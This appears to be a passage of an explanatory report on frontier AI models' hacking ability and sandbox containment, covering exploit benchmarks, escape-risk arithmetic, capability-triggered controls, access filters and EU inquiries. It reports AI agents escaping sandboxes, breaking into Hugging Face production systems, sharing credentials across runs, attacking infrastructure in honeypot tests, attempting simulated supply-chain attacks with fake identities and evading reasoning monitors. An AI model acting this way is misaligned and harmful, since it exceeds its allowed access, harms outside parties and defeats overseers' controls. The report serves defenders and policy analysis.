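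The gap between the first two columns of numbers shows how often an agent retrieved a flag without using the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times. Usually it had found a better flaw nearby, but in a few cases it decided that the intended flaw was useless and looked for something else to attack. An agent that gets stuck on the refund service might likewise attack anything else it can reach.

A time limit can be an important control on a newer model even if it made little difference to an older one. Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour and finished with 16 successes. Mythos Preview had 127 after two hours and 204 after six, and was still improving.

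### Scores since May

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In June, a version of GPT-5.5 specialized for security work had scored 39.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May amount to 17.5%, which is not directly comparable with Astra's score because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort.

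Comparing Astra with Sol is safer, because the same organization ran both models in each test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, which also uses known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The third row is the most informative about ability. Models may have seen old flaws in their training data, so OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that had only recently become public. Both models did much worse on these, but Astra's lead grew to about seven times Sol's score. However, 20 flaws is a small sample.

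FrontierCyber is closer to a real attack because the model gets a goal, such as running code on an up-to-date program, but no hint about where a flaw might be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

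OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. The two assessments may differ in their targets or in how much the experts guided the model. Sandbox designers should plan for the stronger result.

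An outdated test can hide this kind of progress. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Mythos Preview's large lead in writing exploits became clear only with newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym.

### How small risks add up

The following figures are invented. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out of its sandbox. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

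$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A large developer can easily reach that number of runs, since Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006. To bring the 63% down to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in a million per run, which is far too low to confirm by testing. If the payments company runs 200 exploit jobs a year, its annual risk at the original failure rate is only about 2%.

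As with network isolation, a second layer helps much less if one fault can open both. If two independent layers fail together 1 time in 10,000, and a shared fault occurs 1 time in 1,000, the combined risk is

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

This is about eleven times worse, and it turns the 63% chance over 10,000 runs into a near certainty.

A better model can weaken both layers at once. If each layer's failure rate rises fivefold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the chance that both fail together rises 25-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. Two layers are still much better than one, but an operator who relies on the combined risk calculated for last year's model can badly underestimate the risk from this year's.

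### Why real runs are not independent

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that the outcomes of different runs are independent. Real runs usually share a sandbox design, so a vulnerability in that design affects all of them.

This makes failures cluster. Suppose one sandbox design in 10,000 has a hole that every run finds. A run chosen at random still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. But the chance of any escape in 10,000 runs of the same design is also 1 in 10,000, far below the 63% it would be if runs failed independently. If one run escapes, all 10,000 do. A long record without incidents is weak evidence that the next model will stay inside, because all those runs tested the same design against the same level of ability.

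Agents can also help agents in other runs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes agents sharing credentials and techniques across runs. On July 19, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to the package service using key material that earlier agents had left there. After the first success, later runs were much more likely to succeed than the original failure rate implied.

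During training, some agents earned rewards after probing their environment in ways OpenAI had not intended, and the rewards reinforced this behaviour. The behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion. An unnoticed failure during training can therefore affect every later run of that model.

New sandboxes, separate credentials and the removal of shared services reduce these connections, but they can't remove the one that comes from using the same model and design. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to scale.

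### Controls tied to a model's ability

One response is to decide in advance which abilities will trigger stricter controls. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.
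- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it confirmed the rating on September 1.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | Controls |
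|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Astra might be Critical | Isolated test environments, restricted tools and network access, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of all Astra agents. OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules |
| August 18 | Astra might be Critical | The strictest security level for work on Astra and for all cyber-related work. Many tasks stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to the new environment |
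| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions in customers' use |

The best part of this process is that OpenAI applied the stricter controls on doubt alone. Waiting for proof would have delayed them by 25 days. Developers have to act early because they can measure a model's hacking ability only by letting it hack, so the test environment must contain a model whose strength they don't yet know.

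The threshold was still too high to prevent the summer's main incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, had only the lower rating of High, and Astra was not involved. To escape a sandbox, a model only has to defeat that sandbox, not many well-protected systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond the current framework, and its monitoring rule for training and evaluations now starts at Sol's level of ability.

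The payments company should treat a new model as a change to its sandbox, though it doesn't need a framework of its own. Before giving a new model its first exploit job, the company can repeat the escape test on it, install any missing patches and recheck what the sandbox can reach. It should do the same before raising the time limit, because Mythos Preview improved so much with extra hours. The company should also ask its provider for a fixed model version, so that the model can't change between the test and the job.

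### Access to the model itself

Developers can also control who uses a model's hacking abilities. They block most users from high-risk tasks and relax the restrictions for defenders they have vetted.

Filters can be very effective against ordinary requests. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of ExploitGym attempts before the agent could call a single tool. In the remaining attempts, the agent explored its environment but made no progress towards an exploit. Determined users are harder to stop. When OpenAI tested requests written to get around the restrictions, Astra itself refused 91.5% of them and Sol 59%. OpenAI adds filters outside the model to catch some of the rest.

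Anthropic's terms come from Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share an underlying model but have different safeguards.

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, at Astra's launch in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General users | Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, which means simulated attacks on a system. The older Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead | Astra reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proofs of concept |
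| Vetted defenders | Organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program | A small group of testers has access first, followed by members of the Daybreak Blue programme |
| Other routes | Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws | OpenAI planned to loosen some restrictions in the following weeks |

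The payments company's audit agent can work under the general terms, but its exploit agent probably can't. The company would have to apply for vetted access or use a less capable model.

Filters can also make a test result misleading. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, and that a task started through its API would then end. If the harness records this as "no exploit found", the company may conclude that a dangerous flaw is harmless. The same mistake is possible if Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable. The harness should record every refusal and which model produced each answer, and the company should count a blocked job as unfinished.

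These interruptions may become rarer. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards just as strong.

Vetted access, though, removes some of the restrictions that would otherwise stop an agent from attacking, which makes an exploit agent both more useful and harder to contain. Vetting also confirms who the user is, but reveals little about how well their sandbox works. AISI, a government body, is entitled to test models with their filters off, yet its agents still acted against real people. A provider could reasonably ask for evidence of isolation before granting access, as Anthropic now does with outside organizations that test its unreleased models.

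Access rules also don't restrict models that anyone can download and run, so the payments company has to assume that some attackers will have a capable, unfiltered model and protect its production systems accordingly.

### When configuration matters more than skill

Several of the 2026 incidents are poor examples of growing hacking ability. At Irregular, the internet connection was open by mistake, and Claude got into real systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. AISI had opened its connection on purpose. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and that Meta blamed a testing company's misconfiguration. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* identifies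 the company as Irregular.

A much weaker model could have used the same open connections. Because there was no working boundary to defeat, these cases don't show that the same sandbox becomes less effective as models improve.

In OpenAI's July incident, the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then escaped again the same way after OpenAI had fixed the first ones. A model that could not find new flaws would probably have stayed inside. Ability also affects what happens after an escape. An agent with an open connection and little skill might send a few strange requests, while OpenAI's agents took over parts of another company's production systems.

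Most companies should start by closing open connections and removing stray credentials, because these steps work against every model and take little effort. Protection against unknown flaws matters more as models improve, but it doesn't help if an agent can get out through a gap in the firewall.

### When behaviour matters more than skill

A model can be very good at hacking and still not try to leave its sandbox. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments described in OpenAI's technical report, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the agent ran with the harness and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The baseline used the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models. The Codex harness didn't make the model worse at hacking,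 so this is strong evidence that instructions and tools affect the first factor in the formula.

However, the 1% is a share of the baseline rate, not of all runs. If a model attacked its surroundings in half of all runs, a reduction to 1% of that rate would still leave one attack in 200 runs, or about 50 in 10,000. Preliminary results may also look better than later ones. A system prompt also offers less protection against an agent that has read a planted instruction.

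Training can change behaviour too. OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to build "honeypot" tests, which tempt the model to cheat by attacking the systems around it. *Path to Astra* reports that Sol, without production safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests. The launch announcement two days later gives 48%. Both put Astra's rate at zero, and Astra still solved some of the tasks without cheating. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 finds more flaws than its predecessor but showed less tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

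A score of zero provides limited reassurance, because a short test can miss rare failures and the model may behave differently in situations the test didn't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Socket, which sells software security products, pointed out these findings in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, but OpenAI itself published them.

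OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. Better behaviour makes an escape attempt less likely, but a more capable model that does try has a better chance of succeeding and may be harder to catch.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

A developer may consider its models safe mainly because they lack the ability to cause serious harm, rather than because they wouldn't cause it if they could. That safety will disappear as the models' ability grows, even if the developer's safeguards stay the same.

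Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating doesn't show how much of the remaining safety comes from limited ability. Catastrophic harm is also a much higher threshold than escaping one sandbox, which models had already shown in July that they could do.

### What defenders gain

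The same progress helps the people who build and maintain the boundaries. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Pogorelec, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. In a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws. The test doesn't show how many of these the model could exploit.

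Grinstead's comment supports both sides. Better models can make software safer over time, since each flaw Mozilla fixes is one fewer for attackers to use. But Mythos 5.2 found many flaws in the same browser that earlier models had missed. A sandbox that has survived every attack by one model can still have weaknesses that the next model will find.

Defenders have some advantages inside their own sandboxes that they lack on the open internet. The payments company decides when a new model starts work, so it can first have the model attack an empty sandbox. It can also remove a service completely, which protects against flaws in that service that no model has found yet. The operator of a public website can't remove a service that its customers need.

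A model may find twenty flaws in an afternoon, but the sandbox only becomes safer when someone fixes them. The company could therefore delay exploit jobs until the company has installed patches for every serious flaw in the sandbox's own software.

### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of these controls themselves. The European Commission is now considering whether the law required more. Its AI Office has sent both companies requests for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and Claude's access to three outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, so its requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

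Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6. Formal investigations could begin in December, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The EU's AI Act may not apply. Lawyers in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) dispute its reach, and some argue that a research exemption covers these tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

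Both sides can find support in that wording. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and meant to test in isolation. But the agents broke into real production systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, is a commercial product. The Commission could also argue that a developer's duty to manage the risks of a model on the market covers how it tests that model.

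A broad reading of the exemption would leave internal testing largely to voluntary rules like OpenAI's, even though that is when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. A narrow reading would give developers a legal reason to strengthen isolation before each new model. It could also discourage them from running hard tests or disclosing what went wrong, unless regulators count quick, honest reporting in a developer's favour.
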